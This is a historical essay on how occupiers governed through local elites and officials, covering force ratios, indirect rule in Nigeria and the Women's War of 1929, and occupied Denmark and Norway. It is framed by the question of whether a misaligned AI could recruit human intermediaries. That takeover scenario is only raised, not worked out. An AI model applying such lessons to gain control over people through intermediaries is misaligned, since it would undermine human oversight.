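# How occupiers rule through local elites and officials, and whether an AI could do the same

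## Why occupiers govern through local officials

An occupier is a power that controls a territory it did not previously govern, whether or not it claims the territory as its own. Examples include colonial empires, Germany in western Europe between 1940 and 1945, the United States in Japan after 1945, and the coalition that invaded Iraq in 2003. Most of these powers ruled through intermediaries, local people or bodies that carry out an occupier's rule over the population. These included chiefs, mayors, police officers, and sometimes a whole national government. Writers on AI risk have asked whether a misaligned AI, one whose aims differ from those its makers intended, could also find intermediaries. The answer depends on why human occupiers needed them, and the most obvious reason is that occupiers had too few people of their own.

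### The arithmetic

American planners' rule of thumb is that holding a disordered country takes about 20 security personnel, counting soldiers, paramilitaries and police, for every 1,000 inhabitants, or 200,000 for a country of 10 million. These personnel have to be rotated, so the total force must be several times larger. According to Quinlivan's *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), soldiers on six-month tours get 24 months between tours if a fifth of the force is deployed at a time, but only 12 if a third is. The occupier would therefore need about a million troops to allow the longer break, or 600,000 to allow the shorter one. Estimates of this kind have influenced policy, as when Douglas MacArthur argued in 1946 for keeping Japan's emperor.

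Moore (2013) explains in *Counterinsurgency force ratio* that planners base force ratios on the number of inhabitants because they can't count insurgents precisely. Quinlivan had collected such ratios from past operations and ordinary policing, and they vary widely. The last column below applies each ratio to a country of 10 million people.

| Case in Quinlivan | Security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants | Equivalent for 10 million |
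|---|---|---|
| US Constabulary in occupied Germany | 2.2 | 22,000 |
| Police in the United States | 2.3 | 23,000 |
| Indian forces in Punjab, early 1990s | 5.7 | 57,000 |
| US forces in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 66,000 |
| Malaya, 1952 | about 20 | about 200,000 |
| Northern Ireland | about 20 | about 200,000 |

Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and set no threshold. The threshold arrived in 2006, when the US Army and Marine Corps put 20 per 1,000 into their counterinsurgency manual in the middle of the Iraq war. It didn't last. Woodford (2016), in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency*, recounts how the joint manual of 2009 left the number out and how the revisions of 2013 and 2014 contained no benchmark at all. (Woodford also credits Quinlivan with the finding that success required 20 per 1,000, which is how many people remember the article and is more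 than Quinlivan claimed.)

The best statistical support comes from Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues (2010), in *Force Sizing for Stability Operations*, a study for the Pentagon. From 41 counterinsurgency wars since 1945, they estimated a 50 percent chance of success at 16 troops per 1,000 people and a 75 percent chance at 40. Much of that result depends on two choices. They divided the number of troops by the population of the area where fighting took place, while most other researchers had used the population of the whole country. They also counted any war in which the government side avoided military defeat, including stalemates, as a success.

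Others found a weaker link between troop density and success. According to Woodford, two analysts at the US Army's analysis centre dropped troop density from their model because it did not correlate significantly with who won. Jeffrey Friedman studied 173 insurgencies and found no support for a threshold at 20 troops per 1,000. In his model, going from 5 to 80 troops per 1,000 raised the probability of success by less than 15 percent. More troops probably help somewhat, but nobody has shown that 20 is a threshold.

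The 200,000 figure is best read as an order of magnitude for a country in revolt. The roughly tenfold gap between the top and bottom of the table matters more. The German row describes a defeated population that mostly obeyed, and Quinlivan judged the Constabulary "entirely adequate" for its limited job of public order and black-market control. But a low ratio doesn't produce obedience. The United Nations mission in Cambodia in the early 1990s had the same ratio as Germany, 2.2 per 1,000, but no presence of its own outside the large towns and no plausible means of coercing anyone. It supervised about 60,000 Cambodian police, who handled day-to-day law and order.

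Even where the ratio of security personnel to residents is high, many of the personnel are local. Malaya, the textbook case of saturating a country with force, relied on local recruits. About 71,000 of its 111,000 full-time security personnel belonged to the Malayan police, most of them special constables. Soldiers, including the Malay Regiment, numbered about 7 per 1,000 residents.

### What soldiers cannot bring with them

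Even if the occupier finds its 200,000, few of them can read the land register. They don't know which villages paid their taxes last year, which bridge floods in March, or which of two men claiming to be the headman is telling the truth. The existing administration has this information in its files, or its clerks remember it. Much of it would take years to rebuild, and some of it a clerk learned only by dealing with the same families for two decades.

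Historians of empire now treat occupiers' need for local knowledge as a central problem. *Cooperation and Empire*, a collection edited by Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues, covers European empires from the sixteenth to the twentieth century. The editors describe intermediaries as giving access to knowledge of local politics, economies and revenue systems. They cite Jürgen Osterhammel's point that the Europeans sent too few people and too little material to expand without understanding the societies they entered. Ghulam Husain Khan, whose family had served the Mughal rulers of India and the nawabs of Bengal, offered his services to the British in the 1770s. He thought the British would never understand the country's customs or principles of government, and they employed men like him partly because they lacked that understanding.

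An occupier who keeps local officials in place also benefits from a habit of obedience that formed long before the occupation. People pay a tax demand when it comes from the office that sent last year's and carries a signature they recognise. A foreign soldier with the same demand has to enforce it door by door, and enforcement on that scale would again require the 200,000.

### Robinson's theory of collaboration

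The British historian Ronald Robinson turned these observations into a theory in a 1972 essay, "Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism". He asked how "a handful of European pro-consuls" had managed whole societies in Africa and Asia, and how fairly small nationalist elites later got the Europeans to leave. His answer to both questions was collaboration, a word he used without its wartime sense of treason.

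The outsider has something local leaders want, such as money, weapons, trade or backing against a rival, and offers it to some leaders but not others. In return, those leaders get their people to pay taxes, provide labour or simply not resist. They can do this because the people already accept that their leaders have some claim on them, and the outsider has no such claim.

The leader therefore has to keep two bargains at once, one with the outsider and one with his own people, and each limits the other. If he gets too little out of his people, the outsider looks for someone else. If he demands too much of them, or has too little to show for it, they stop listening to him, and he becomes useless to the outsider, however little he asks for in return. Robinson thought the bargain at home was the more important of the two.

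Rule through an intermediary fails when the intermediary loses the trust of either the outsider or the local population. The outsider must then demand less or take over the work itself, which is much more expensive. Robinson attributed much of nineteenth-century annexation to the breakdown of informal arrangements, which Europeans moved in to replace. He explained the end of empire similarly, arguing that nationalists drew away the people on whom colonial governments depended. Once no willing intermediaries with a following remained, the rulers left or were forced out.

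The bargain is risky for the intermediary, who delivers now in exchange for favours and protection later. By then the outsider may be strong enough to do without him. This is a commitment problem, meaning that a promise is hard to believe when its maker will later have the power and a reason to break it. Robinson's scheme contains a partial remedy for as long as the outsider needs compliance every year, because it then needs the intermediary every year too.

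Critics can fairly call this a truism, since a few people cannot rule many without help. Bührer and colleagues partly agree, but add that most historians before Robinson ignored the helpers. I would draw the line between what is obvious and what isn't differently.

The objection is strong against the bare claim that empires had local help, which could cover anyone from a king to a porter. It is weaker against the account of the two bargains, because that account could be shown to be false. It would count against the account if an occupier kept control for years through intermediaries whom their own people despised, or lost control while its intermediaries still had their people's trust. But if the only sign that an empire has run out of collaborators is that it left, the account is circular and doesn't explain why it left.

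Later historians accepted the mechanism but disagreed about its scope. Colin Newbury proposed replacing "collaborator" with "patron" and "client", a model that suits early encounters in which the Europeans were the clients. In Hyderabad in the late eighteenth century, British envoys had to follow Indo-Persian court etiquette, and the Nizam cooperated in return for troops to use against his Indian rivals. Other scholars shifted attention from the elites Robinson studied to interpreters, clerks and guards. Bührer and colleagues prefer the term "cooperation" but warn that it can make exploitation sound benign, because the colonial state usually tried to enforce cooperation with violence when it failed. They reserve "collaboration" for people who served voluntarily, knowing that the newcomers would wreck the existing order.

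### Forms of rule and forms of collaboration

Indirect rule is government through local authorities who keep their offices and take direction from the occupier. Under direct rule, the occupier's own officials govern down to the local level. In a modern state, the occupier can set up a supervisory administration, a small staff that instructs and checks the existing national administration.

The term comes from Werner Best, an SS lawyer who oversaw the French administration from the German military command in Paris. In 1941 he compared how many German officials were needed to rule France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Denmark and the Protectorate of Bohemia and Moravia (the occupied Czech lands). Denmark needed the fewest, with under a hundred German officials dealing with a government responsible for nearly four million people, or roughly one official for every 40,000. The Protectorate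 needed the most because Germans held posts much further down in its administration. Best concluded that it was better to rule with fewer German officials.

He had a stake in that conclusion, since he worked in a supervisory administration. His comparison also counts only officials, though German troops backed them in all these countries. The Danish figure shows how few people it takes to instruct a working administration once an army has taken control.

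In a 1968 article on wartime France, the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann drew the standard distinction between state collaboration and collaborationism. State collaboration is cooperation by a government or civil service in what it believes is the country's interest. Some who practised it gave way reluctantly to necessity, and others hoped to benefit from it. Collaborationism is cooperation out of sympathy with the occupier's ideology. The distinction is based on motive, which is a poor guide to the harm done. A police chief who disliked the Nazis still commanded a police force, so he could do more for them than a local fascist party could.

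Both of Hoffmann's categories apply to people who know whom they are serving. An unwitting intermediary helps a ruler without knowing whom or what the work is for, like a clerk who compiles a list of addresses in response to a request that reached him through three other offices.

### The legal reason to stay

Officials under occupation could also point to the law. Most European states had accepted the Hague Regulations of 1907, which set rules for land warfare. Under Article 43, once authority has in fact passed to an occupier, it must do what it can to restore and maintain public order and civil life, and it must respect the laws already in force unless "absolutely prevented". The authentic French phrase, *l'ordre et la vie publics*, is usually translated as "public order and safety", but it covers courts, schools and food supply as well as policing. Article 48 adds that an occupier who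 collects the state's taxes should follow the existing rules of assessment as far as possible. An occupier can hardly carry out these duties without the existing officials.

Article 43 binds the occupier and does not require officials to stay, but officials could cite it to justify staying. A registrar who records births under the pre-war law is applying his own country's law, and the occupier is obliged to let him. Article 45 forbids an occupier to make inhabitants swear allegiance to it, so in principle the registrar could keep working without changing sides.

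This leads easily to the lesser-evil argument, that staying in office under an occupier spares the population something worse. If the registrar resigns, the occupier may appoint a zealot, or nobody, and then people can't get ration cards. But the exception in Article 43 leaves room for the occupier's own decrees. The registrar who stayed to record births may next receive an order to list residents by religion, and the Regulations give him no clear point at which to stop. He may also be purged, meaning removed from office for his past conduct or membership, either by the arriving occupier for having served the old government or by the returning government for having served the occupier.

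## British indirect rule in Nigeria

The best-known system of indirect rule developed in northern Nigeria, where Frederick Lugard, a British army officer, became High Commissioner in 1900. Much of his territory belonged to the Sokoto Caliphate, a Muslim empire that Fulani reformers had founded a century earlier. Emirs governed its provinces under a sultan at Sokoto. Lugard's troops took Kano in February 1903 and Sokoto in March. They numbered about a thousand at most, and nearly all were Africans under British officers.

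Lugard then told the notables of Sokoto that conquest had given the Fulani the right to levy taxes and appoint rulers, and that the British had now taken that right from them by conquest too. He claimed the power to appoint every emir and mostly used it to keep emirs in office or replace them with relatives, as he did at Sokoto, where the sultan had fled.

### Emirs, courts and treasuries

The British needed revenue and found a tax system already in place. In his *Memorandum on Taxation of Natives in Northern Nigeria* (1907), Lugard called the original system "extraordinarily complete and well organised", with death duties and complicated taxes on traders. He merged many of the separate levies into a general assessment. Village heads collected the tax and passed it to district heads, who passed it to the emir. The proceeds supported the British and native administrations equally.

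Lugard complained that the emirs had spent their old revenue on harems, scents and embroidered robes, and none of it on public works. He was defending a policy that took half of that revenue, so his account is hardly neutral. He also changed who collected it. Many districts had belonged to titled men who lived at the emir's capital and sent agents to collect the money, and Lugard wanted these men to live in the districts they taxed. He admitted that in the emirate of Nupe they could not be persuaded to move, and that they found other work.

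From about 1911 each large emirate had a native treasury with a written budget, which paid fixed salaries to the emir, his judges and his police. Muslim judges continued to apply Islamic law, and the emir's own court heard the most serious cases. British officials could review the judgments, and a death sentence needed the governor's approval. Some emirs still followed their own rules within this system. The emirs of Sokoto and Kano refused any share of court fines, telling the British that justice came from God.

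A British Resident in each province advised the emir. An emir who ignored the advice too often risked losing his throne, and in 1931 the British forced out even the sultan of Sokoto. The Resident's staff also monitored finances. In a 1943 survey of native administration across British tropical Africa, Lord Hailey reported that most native treasuries could not issue a cheque without a district officer's countersignature (excerpted in Trask 2004, *England's Indirect Rule in Its African Colonies*).

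The arrangement faced a serious test in 1906, when rebels at Satiru, a village near Sokoto, destroyed a British-led column while most of Lugard's soldiers were far away. The new sultan sided with the British, and his men helped to crush the rising. The rebels, many of them runaway slaves, threatened his rule as much as Lugard's, which helps explain his loyalty.

Britain governed Nigeria with few officials of its own. *The Economic Legacies of the 'Thin White Line'* (Richens, 2009) reports that barely 3,000 European administrators governed nearly 90 million people across the British, French and Belgian colonies in Africa in the late 1930s, or one for every 30,000. The historian Anthony Kirk-Greene coined the phrase "thin white line" for these administrators, and the figure usually quoted from his work for Nigeria is just under 400. *Native Administration in Nigeria* (Perham, 1937) gives the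 population in the 1931 census as just under 20 million, so each administrator governed about 50,000 people. By this measure the British were spread more thinly in Nigeria than the Germans later were in Denmark, though the count leaves out soldiers, police and technical staff in both countries.

### Chiefs by appointment

The south-east had no emirs. Most Igbo and Ibibio people lived in villages where elders, title-holders, age groups and women's associations settled disputes, and hardly anyone had authority beyond their own village. The British wanted one man to deal with in each place, so from the 1890s they picked men and gave each a certificate, called a warrant, that entitled him to sit on a Native Court.

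Some of these warrant chiefs were already local leaders. Many were ambitious young men who had made themselves useful, and some villages, unsure why the British wanted a man, reportedly put forward someone they didn't need. A warrant chief judged cases and called out labour for roads. He could take bribes from both sides of a lawsuit, and villagers had no customary way to remove him because he had not been chosen by custom. Of Robinson's two bargains, he had only the one with the British and lacked the one with his own people, much like Vidkun Quisling in occupied Norway.

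Hailey later named south-eastern Nigeria among the most typical places where officials had misjudged who held authority. The British had taken over an existing tax in the emirates, but in the south-east they had to introduce one. In 1928 they began to collect a direct tax from adult men there through the warrant chiefs. Officials had counted the men beforehand and played down any link between the count and a tax.

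### The Women's War

In the autumn of 1929, a new district officer in Bende, in Igbo country, decided that the tax rolls were inadequate and ordered a new count that would include women, children and livestock. People who remembered the last count concluded that women would be taxed too. The price of palm oil, which many women processed and sold, was falling.

Okugo, the warrant chief of Oloko, sent a schoolteacher named Emeruwa to do the counting. In late November Emeruwa told a woman called Nwanyeruwa to count her goats, sheep and people. She asked whether his mother had been counted, and they fought. Nwanyeruwa told a women's meeting what had happened, and the women sent palm leaves to neighbouring villages as a summons.

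Thousands of women came to Oloko, "sat on" Okugo and demanded his cap of office. Sitting on a man was an established sanction in which women gathered at his compound, sang about what he had done and danced until he made amends, sometimes damaging his house. The district officer assured them that women would not pay tax, and a British court sentenced Okugo to two years in prison.

The women of Oloko had won, but the protest spread across Owerri and Calabar provinces and turned against the chiefs as well as the tax. Crowds of women attacked Native Courts, burned several of them, released prisoners and looted European trading stores. In mid-December police and soldiers fired on crowds in several places, killing more than 30 people at Opobo. The usual estimate is that about 55 people died altogether, nearly all of them women.

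A first inquiry by two officials cleared the men who had given the orders to fire. After protests, the government appointed a larger commission, which included two African lawyers from Lagos and heard hundreds of witnesses. It named fear of a tax on women as the main cause of the unrest and found widespread resentment of the Native Courts and their chiefs behind the unrest. The file containing its report is titled *Native unrest in Calabar and Owerri Provinces* (1930). The Igbo name for the events is *Ogu Umunwanyi*, the Women's War.

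The British then abolished the warrant chief system and replaced its courts with ones closer to the older institutions. Officials first had to find out what those institutions were, and they wrote some 200 reports on them in the early 1930s. Richens quotes an official from Sierra Leone who visited Nigeria in 1935 and described how officers traced a people's history and then looked for an authority that people "will accept and obey now", even if it did not quite match the ancient one. Larger councils of village representatives took over from the chiefs and a few women sat on the new courts, but the tax on men remained.

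Rule through men without local authority can last. The warrant chiefs had been in place for more than 30 years, and in 1928 they collected a new tax from men without a comparable revolt. British columns had broken armed resistance in the region before the chiefs took office, and people knew that the soldiers could return. The chiefs' weakness showed when the government wanted something new from the population. Okugo could only pass down the order for the count, whereas an emir could have explained it, bargained over it or warned the Resident against it.

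### Whether indirect rule made chiefs despotic

In *Citizen and Subject* (1996), the Ugandan political theorist Mahmood Mamdani generalized the warrant chief's position into a criticism of indirect rule. He argued that before colonial rule, councils, elders and clans limited what most chiefs could do. People could also leave, and another ruler would often take them in because rulers generally wanted more followers.

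Colonial rule weakened these checks and produced what Mamdani called "decentralized despotism". A chief now kept his post by satisfying a British official, who cared mainly about tax and order. The same chief could make a rule, judge those who broke it and collect the fine, and he could call on the colonial police if his people resisted. Moving away from a chief became less useful because colonial law assigned each person to a tribe with its own customary law and its own authority.

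British officials supplied some evidence for this themselves. In his tax memorandum, Lugard worried that recently enslaved people would leave their masters and found settlements with "allegiance to no chief or clan". His scheme placed them at once under the headman of the district where they settled. In 1943 Hailey warned his colleagues against saving time by dealing only with the chief and not the elders. He also saw a risk that a chief would avoid responsibility by telling people he was "working under government orders".

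Other historians reply that this account overstates British power. Richens, drawing on work by Thomas Spear and Sara Berry, describes a colonial state so weak that it had to rely on the chiefs' legitimacy. Once officials had agreed to govern by custom, they had to argue about it with people who knew it better. Chiefs and their rivals used this advantage freely. One official in the Gold Coast, now Ghana, complained that the manufacture of new traditions had become "a rural industry". In the 1930s, chiefs there organised boycotts in which farmers refused to sell their cocoa. Across much of Africa, the British failed to introduce individual rights to buy and sell land.

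The reply convincingly counters the view that chiefs were puppets. It is a weaker objection to Mamdani's argument, because a chief who could defy the district officer was no easier for villagers to restrain. Evidence that villagers could still remove a bad chief would be a stronger objection. The Women's War provides a little such evidence, because the women of Oloko removed Okugo in a couple of weeks, but they needed a British court to do it.

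His argument fits the emirates less well. Emirs were powerful long before Lugard, and the British stopped some of their practices, including slave raiding. But before 1903 an emir had to fear armed rivals. Kano had a civil war over the succession in the 1890s, and British protection made another very unlikely.

Neither side of this dispute says much about Nigerians with a western education, whom indirect rule made little use of. Perham, who admitted that she had relied heavily on officials, wrote in 1937 that parliamentary government in Nigeria was still very far off. Nigeria became independent in 1960 under western-educated party leaders. In a new introduction in 1961, Perham conceded that the British had shown "some political myopia" about this group.

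### Direct and indirect rule compared

Economists have tried to measure whether people were better off in the long run under direct or indirect rule. This is difficult because colonial powers chose which places to rule directly. In India the British annexed the land with better rainfall and left much of the rest to Indian princes, who still governed about 45 percent of the area and 23 percent of the population in 1911. A simple comparison therefore makes direct rule look good for farming.

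*Direct Versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India* (Iyer 2010) uses the deaths of princes without natural heirs to estimate the effect of direct rule separately from that of land quality. Between 1848 and 1856 the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, refused to recognise adopted heirs and claimed the territory of princes who died without a natural one. Whether a prince died without a son in those eight years was largely chance. Such deaths occurred in states covering 20 modern districts, 16 of which came under direct rule.

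The advantage in farming disappeared. In the 1981 and 1991 censuses, directly ruled districts had 37 percent fewer villages with a middle school and 46 percent fewer with a good road. They also had more poverty and higher infant mortality. As a check, Iyer looked at places where princes died without heirs after 1858, after the British had dropped the policy, and found no similar gap.

Her explanation for the difference bears on Lugard's system. The British could depose a prince for misrule, and between 1858 and 1947 they did so in 21 of the 71 states she studied. States where they had done so did no better than areas under direct rule. This is consistent with the threat of removal having kept other princes in line, but doesn't prove that it did, since the British may simply have deposed the worst rulers. Princes also stayed much longer than British officials. In 1936, two in three district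 officers serving under direct rule had been in their posts for less than a year.

The evidence is limited because the 16 annexed districts came from only four states. When Iyer used a stricter test suited to small samples, the combined gap in public goods was borderline significant, and the separate gaps in middle schools and roads were not statistically significant. Indian princes also had more freedom in internal affairs than Nigerian emirs did. Finally, Iyer compared two kinds of colonial rule, so the result cannot show how either would have compared with independence.

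The gap has since closed or nearly closed. In *The Colonial Legacy in India*, Iyer and Weir (2024) repeated the analysis with later censuses and concluded that most of the differences had disappeared by 2001. Their estimates suggest that the gap in middle schools closed more slowly. It was still 8 percentage points in 2001, against nearly 9 in 1991, and was no longer statistically significant mainly because the later estimate was less precise. By 2011 it was close to zero. Iyer and Weir credit Indian government programmes that aimed to equalise access.

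Studies that include Africa have instead linked indirect rule to worse later outcomes. Matthew Lange measured indirect rule in 33 former British colonies by the share of court cases that went to customary courts in 1955. Colonies with a larger share later had less political stability and a weaker rule of law. Richens objects that Lange controlled for few other differences between the colonies. Richens's own study of 33 African colonies found faster growth after independence in those that had had more European administrators per head, especially where political authority had been dispersed before colonial rule.

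That last condition may partly explain why the findings here differ from those for India. An Indian prince usually had a working government, as an emir did, and the British could supervise it from a distance. Where authority had been dispersed, as among the Igbo, an administration with few officials led people to compete for land and office through the chiefs it recognised. Richens proposes roughly this mechanism for Africa, but his evidence is a correlation, and none of these studies tests the explanation on both continents.

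## Denmark and Norway, 1940–1945

Germany invaded Denmark and Norway on 9 April 1940. Each country had a Nazi party that had won just under 2 percent of the vote at the last election. In Denmark the king, the elected government, the courts and the police stayed in place, and Germany ruled through them. Norway's king and government left for Britain after two months of fighting, and Germany came to rule through the Norwegian Nazis. The comparison therefore looks like a test of whether established officials secure compliance for an occupier and party followers do not.

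### The Danish bargain

Denmark's forces stopped fighting within hours, on the orders of King Christian X and his ministers. Germany had promised in a memorandum to respect Denmark's territory and political independence, and the government accepted the occupation under protest. Neither country declared war. German diplomats dealt with Denmark through the two foreign ministries, as they would have with an independent country, and parliament and the parish councils kept working.

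Olesen (2014), in *Besættelsestiden 1940-1945*, describes what each side gained. Germany mainly wanted Denmark as a stepping stone to Norway. Because Danish officials kept order, Germany needed fewer soldiers and staff there, and the mild occupation made good propaganda. The Danes kept their own government. Having lost their trade with Britain, they sold food to Germany in return for fuel and raw materials. Danes ate more calories per head than anyone in Europe except the Swedes and the Swiss. They also paid for the German troops, through accounts at their own central bank.

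The police carried out much of the Danish side of the bargain, which Jensen calls "something for something" in *Wie die Made im Speck?*, a study of the port of Esbjerg. Danish police protected the German army from spies and saboteurs, and in return only Danish police were supposed to act against Danes. On the first morning of the occupation, a German consul asked Esbjerg's police chief, Børge Hebo, to help seize the files of the British and French consuls. Hebo consulted the Ministry of Justice and refused, citing the German memorandum, and the consul accepted this.

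For most of the occupation, 3,000 to 4,000 German soldiers were stationed in Esbjerg, a town of about 32,500 people. That is roughly 100 soldiers per 1,000 residents, five times the American rule of thumb for a country in revolt. The soldiers were there for the airfield and the coast, and Hebo remained responsible for the daily policing of Danes.

Danish ministers feared that Germany would put the Danish Nazis in power, and discussed the danger at 26 cabinet meetings in the first three months of the occupation. Most German officials did not want this, because a Nazi government without public support would have endangered order and food deliveries. But they learned to use the ministers' fear to get what they wanted.

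Erik Scavenius, a diplomat who became Danish foreign minister in July 1940, tried to earn goodwill by meeting German wishes before Berlin expressed them. The Danish government later removed four anti-Nazi politicians from their posts at German insistence. It refused to remove the prime minister, Thorvald Stauning, and the Germans dropped that demand. When Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941, the government interned leading communists in breach of the constitution. It eventually held more than 300, and in August parliament passed a law legalising the arrests retroactively.

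### Best as plenipotentiary

In the autumn of 1942 Hitler sent King Christian X of Denmark a long birthday telegram and got one short line of thanks. In what became known as the Telegram Crisis, Hitler used the slight to demand a more compliant prime minister, and Erik Scavenius took the post in November. Werner Best, the SS lawyer who had compared occupation staffs in 1941, arrived as plenipotentiary, Germany's chief representative in Denmark.

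Hitler now wanted to treat Denmark as an enemy country. Best preferred the existing arrangement, which he thought guaranteed quiet and food exports. He soon got on well with Scavenius.

Best inherited the small organisation of fewer than a hundred officials that he had praised in that comparison. Paul Kanstein oversaw the internal administration, Franz Ebner handled economic affairs, and specialists covered fields such as the press and shipping. *På Førerens ordre* (Lauridsen and Lundtofte, 2024) lists just 15 men who held the top German posts in Denmark between 1933 and 1945, including the generals and admirals. Best did not command the troops, and Lauridsen and Lundtofte count their general, Hermann von Hanneken, among the threats to the arrangement.

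In March 1943 Best let the Danes hold a parliamentary election. Turnout was about 89.5 percent. The cooperating parties won 94.5 percent of the vote and the Danish Nazis about 2 percent, almost the same as in 1939. The illegal Communist Party and its allies had asked voters to cast blank ballots, but only 0.5 percent did.

The election result showed that Danish Nazis had gained nothing from three years of German presence. It is weaker evidence that Danes approved of cooperation, because the Communists could not stand and a vote for one of the old parties was also the safest way to vote against Nazism. Olesen reports that the Danish Nazi party partly fell apart afterwards, which left the Germans without a group they could use to threaten the government.

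### The breakdown of August 1943

In the summer of 1943, Germany was losing on several fronts, Mussolini fell from power, and many Danes thought the war was nearly over. The Royal Danish Library's *The August Uprising 1943* reports that shipyard workers in Odense went on strike on 30 July because the Germans had posted armed guards against sabotage. Strikes and street fights spread to other towns. According to Jensen, the August strike in Esbjerg, where thousands of German soldiers were stationed, set off the wave of general strikes.

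The Danish government put all its prestige into calming the towns. Union leaders and employers supported it, and they still failed. Hitler summoned Best, reprimanded him and sent him back with an ultimatum. On 28 August Best gave the government until four that afternoon to do the following:

- ban strikes and public gatherings of more than five people
- impose a curfew from 8.30 in the evening
- censor the press with German participation
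- set up Danish summary courts
- introduce the death penalty for sabotage

The party leaders refused, and the cabinet went along with them. The king did not accept the ministers' resignation, but they stopped governing anyway. Parliament and the king stopped work too.

On 29 August the German army declared a state of emergency and disarmed the Danish forces, in fighting that killed 23 Danish and five German soldiers. Danish crews sank 30 of their own ships. The Germans arrested 250 people and imposed the measures the government had rejected. There were no strikes in the six weeks of the emergency, so military force did restore order for a time.

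The permanent secretaries, the senior civil servants of each ministry, met over the following days and agreed to keep the administration running for the sake of the population. They now dealt with Best directly and issued ordinances instead of laws. Local councils and food exports continued. In the autumn Best tried to form a new government, but the former prime minister Vilhelm Buhl and other politicians blocked it. Buhl wanted some control over the permanent secretaries, but expected voters to punish any politician who worked openly with the Germans again.

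Germany therefore kept most of what it wanted from Denmark without a Danish government, but it no longer had anyone with an elected leader's authority to ask the public for restraint.

### The escape of the Danish Jews

Danish politicians had made clear that they would never accept the deportation of Jews, and German officials knew that deportations would end cooperation. After 29 August there was no government left to resign in protest. On 8 September Best telegraphed Berlin and proposed deporting the Danish Jews.

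Georg Duckwitz, the shipping expert on Best's staff, learned the date of the raid from Best and warned leading Social Democrats at the end of September. On the eve of the raid, the permanent secretaries offered to have Danish authorities intern the Jews in Denmark if the Germans would not deport them. They argued that internment was the lesser evil, but it might have put the Jews within German reach. Nothing came of the offer. Danes hid their Jewish neighbours and took them by boat to Sweden, rescuing more than 7,000, according to Olesen. The Germans caught just under 500 and sent them to camps, where 52 died.

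Historians still disagree about Best's part in this. According to the Holocaust Historical Society's *Werner Best*, he forbade the German forces to break into Jewish homes, and there is evidence that he sabotaged the deportation. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial institution, also cites evidence that he tried to avert it. Olesen thinks Best proposed the deportation in the first place, probably to regain Hitler's favour.

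Best had good reason to encourage the kinder account. A Danish court sentenced him to death after the war, but higher courts reduced the sentence, and he went free in 1951. He wrote at length about his past while in prison, and Lauridsen's *Werner Bests fængselsoptegnelser 1945-51* treats these writings as an attempt to manipulate the record of it.

Restraint before the raid is also weak evidence of a humane motive. In the Jewish Virtual Library's *Report on the Situation of Danish Jewry and Public Opinion*, a German official advised against measures for the time being while his office prepared a "total arrangement" for later. The telegram and the half-hearted raid are both consistent with Best wanting credit in Berlin and wanting Danish civil servants to keep working. He told Berlin afterwards that the aim had been to rid Denmark of Jews, not to catch as many as possible. His actions can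 be explained without a humane motive, though he may have had one as well.

### Norway from Quisling to Quisling

On the first morning of the invasion, a Norwegian fortress sank the German cruiser *Blücher* in the Oslo fjord. This delayed the Germans long enough for King Haakon VII, the government and parliament to leave the capital. That evening Vidkun Quisling, a former defence minister who led the Norwegian Nazi party, Nasjonal Samling (NS), announced on the radio that he was prime minister and ordered Norwegians to stop resisting. Hitler backed him. The king told his ministers that he would rather abdicate than appoint Quisling, and hardly any officials obeyed Quisling's orders. The Germans dropped him after six days.

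The Supreme Court then appointed an Administrative Council of officials and other respected figures to run the civil administration in occupied areas. For five months southern Norway had something close to the Danish arrangement, although the king and government were still at war with Germany. Josef Terboven, a Nazi regional leader whom Hitler had made Reich commissioner for Norway, negotiated with Norwegian politicians over a permanent arrangement. Under heavy pressure, the politicians made major concessions, and by September a majority in parliament was ready to suspend the king.

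After the talks collapsed, on 25 September 1940 Terboven declared the king and government deposed, ended the Administrative Council and appointed 13 commissarial ministers, whose powers came from him. Nearly all were from NS (Langseth 2020, *Lærerfanger blant vegfolk og «todter»*). Nine days later he decreed that the ministers could dismiss any official whose politics did not give enough assurance that they would support the new order.

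In December 1940 all the judges of Norway's Supreme Court resigned. Terboven, the German Reichskommissar, had told them that the courts could not review his decrees, and they replied that they could not accept this and still do their duty under the constitution. Quisling's party, Nasjonal Samling, filled the empty seats with its own appointees, while most lower courts went on working. On 1 February 1942 Terboven made Quisling "minister president" of a national government, but kept the real power himself.

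### The teachers' refusal

Quisling wanted a corporative state, in which party-controlled organisations would represent each occupation. He started with the teachers. On 5 February 1942 he created a compulsory teachers' union under NS leadership and made service in the party's youth organisation compulsory for children.

The teachers had already resisted in 1940, when the minister for church and education asked each of them to sign a declaration of loyalty to the party's programme. They forestalled him with their own declaration, promising to be true to their calling and their conscience, and to follow rules that their superiors *rightfully* issued.

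This time a secret group in Oslo drafted a short statement of refusal. Each teacher copied it out, signed it with name and address, and posted it to the authorities. An estimated 8,000 to 10,000 of the 12,000 teachers did so, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, which follows the Norwegian historian Magne Skodvin. Because each teacher sent the statement separately, the government could not stop the protest by arresting a committee.

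Quisling closed the schools for a month. Officially this was a holiday to save fuel, according to MacGregor Is History's *Lararprotester 1942* (2026). Children were at home with nothing to do, and some 200,000 parents wrote letters of protest. Many teachers taught privately. The government threatened to stop their pay and stopped it in some districts, but underground organisations supported those who lost their income.

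On 20 March the police arrested about 1,100 male teachers. Guards starved and mistreated many of them to make them withdraw their letters. Only 32 gave in, according to a retelling by the Future of Freedom Foundation, an American libertarian group. In April the Germans put 499 of them on a crowded steamer to Kirkenes, in the far north near the Soviet border, and another 147 followed in May. NTNU, the university in Trondheim, reports that at least one died.

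Published counts differ, as the The Barents Observer's *70 years anniversary for teachers’ resistance* figures in the table illustrate.

| Source | Teachers in Norway | Refused | Arrested | Sent to Kirkenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Nonviolent Action Database | 12,000 | 8,000–10,000 | about 1,000 | 499 |
| The Barents Observer | 14,000 | 12,000 | over 1,100 | 500 |
| MacGregor Is History | about 14,000 | – | 1,100 | 641 |
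| Langseth | – | – | – | 646 |

The lower figures for Kirkenes probably leave out the second ship. The share who refused was between two thirds and six sevenths. TIME's wartime figure of about 98 percent is probably too high.

At Kirkenes the teachers unloaded ships and built a road to a reserve harbour. The Germans had first put 120 local miners on the road, who had done almost no work. Johannes Irgens, an engineer in the Norwegian road service, at first refused to have anything to do with the teachers, but then slipped in among the prisoners on the quay to ask what they wanted. They agreed that the road service should work alongside them, because its staff could then smuggle in food and letters. The teachers described their working pace as the golden mean between "almost nothing and absolutely nothing".

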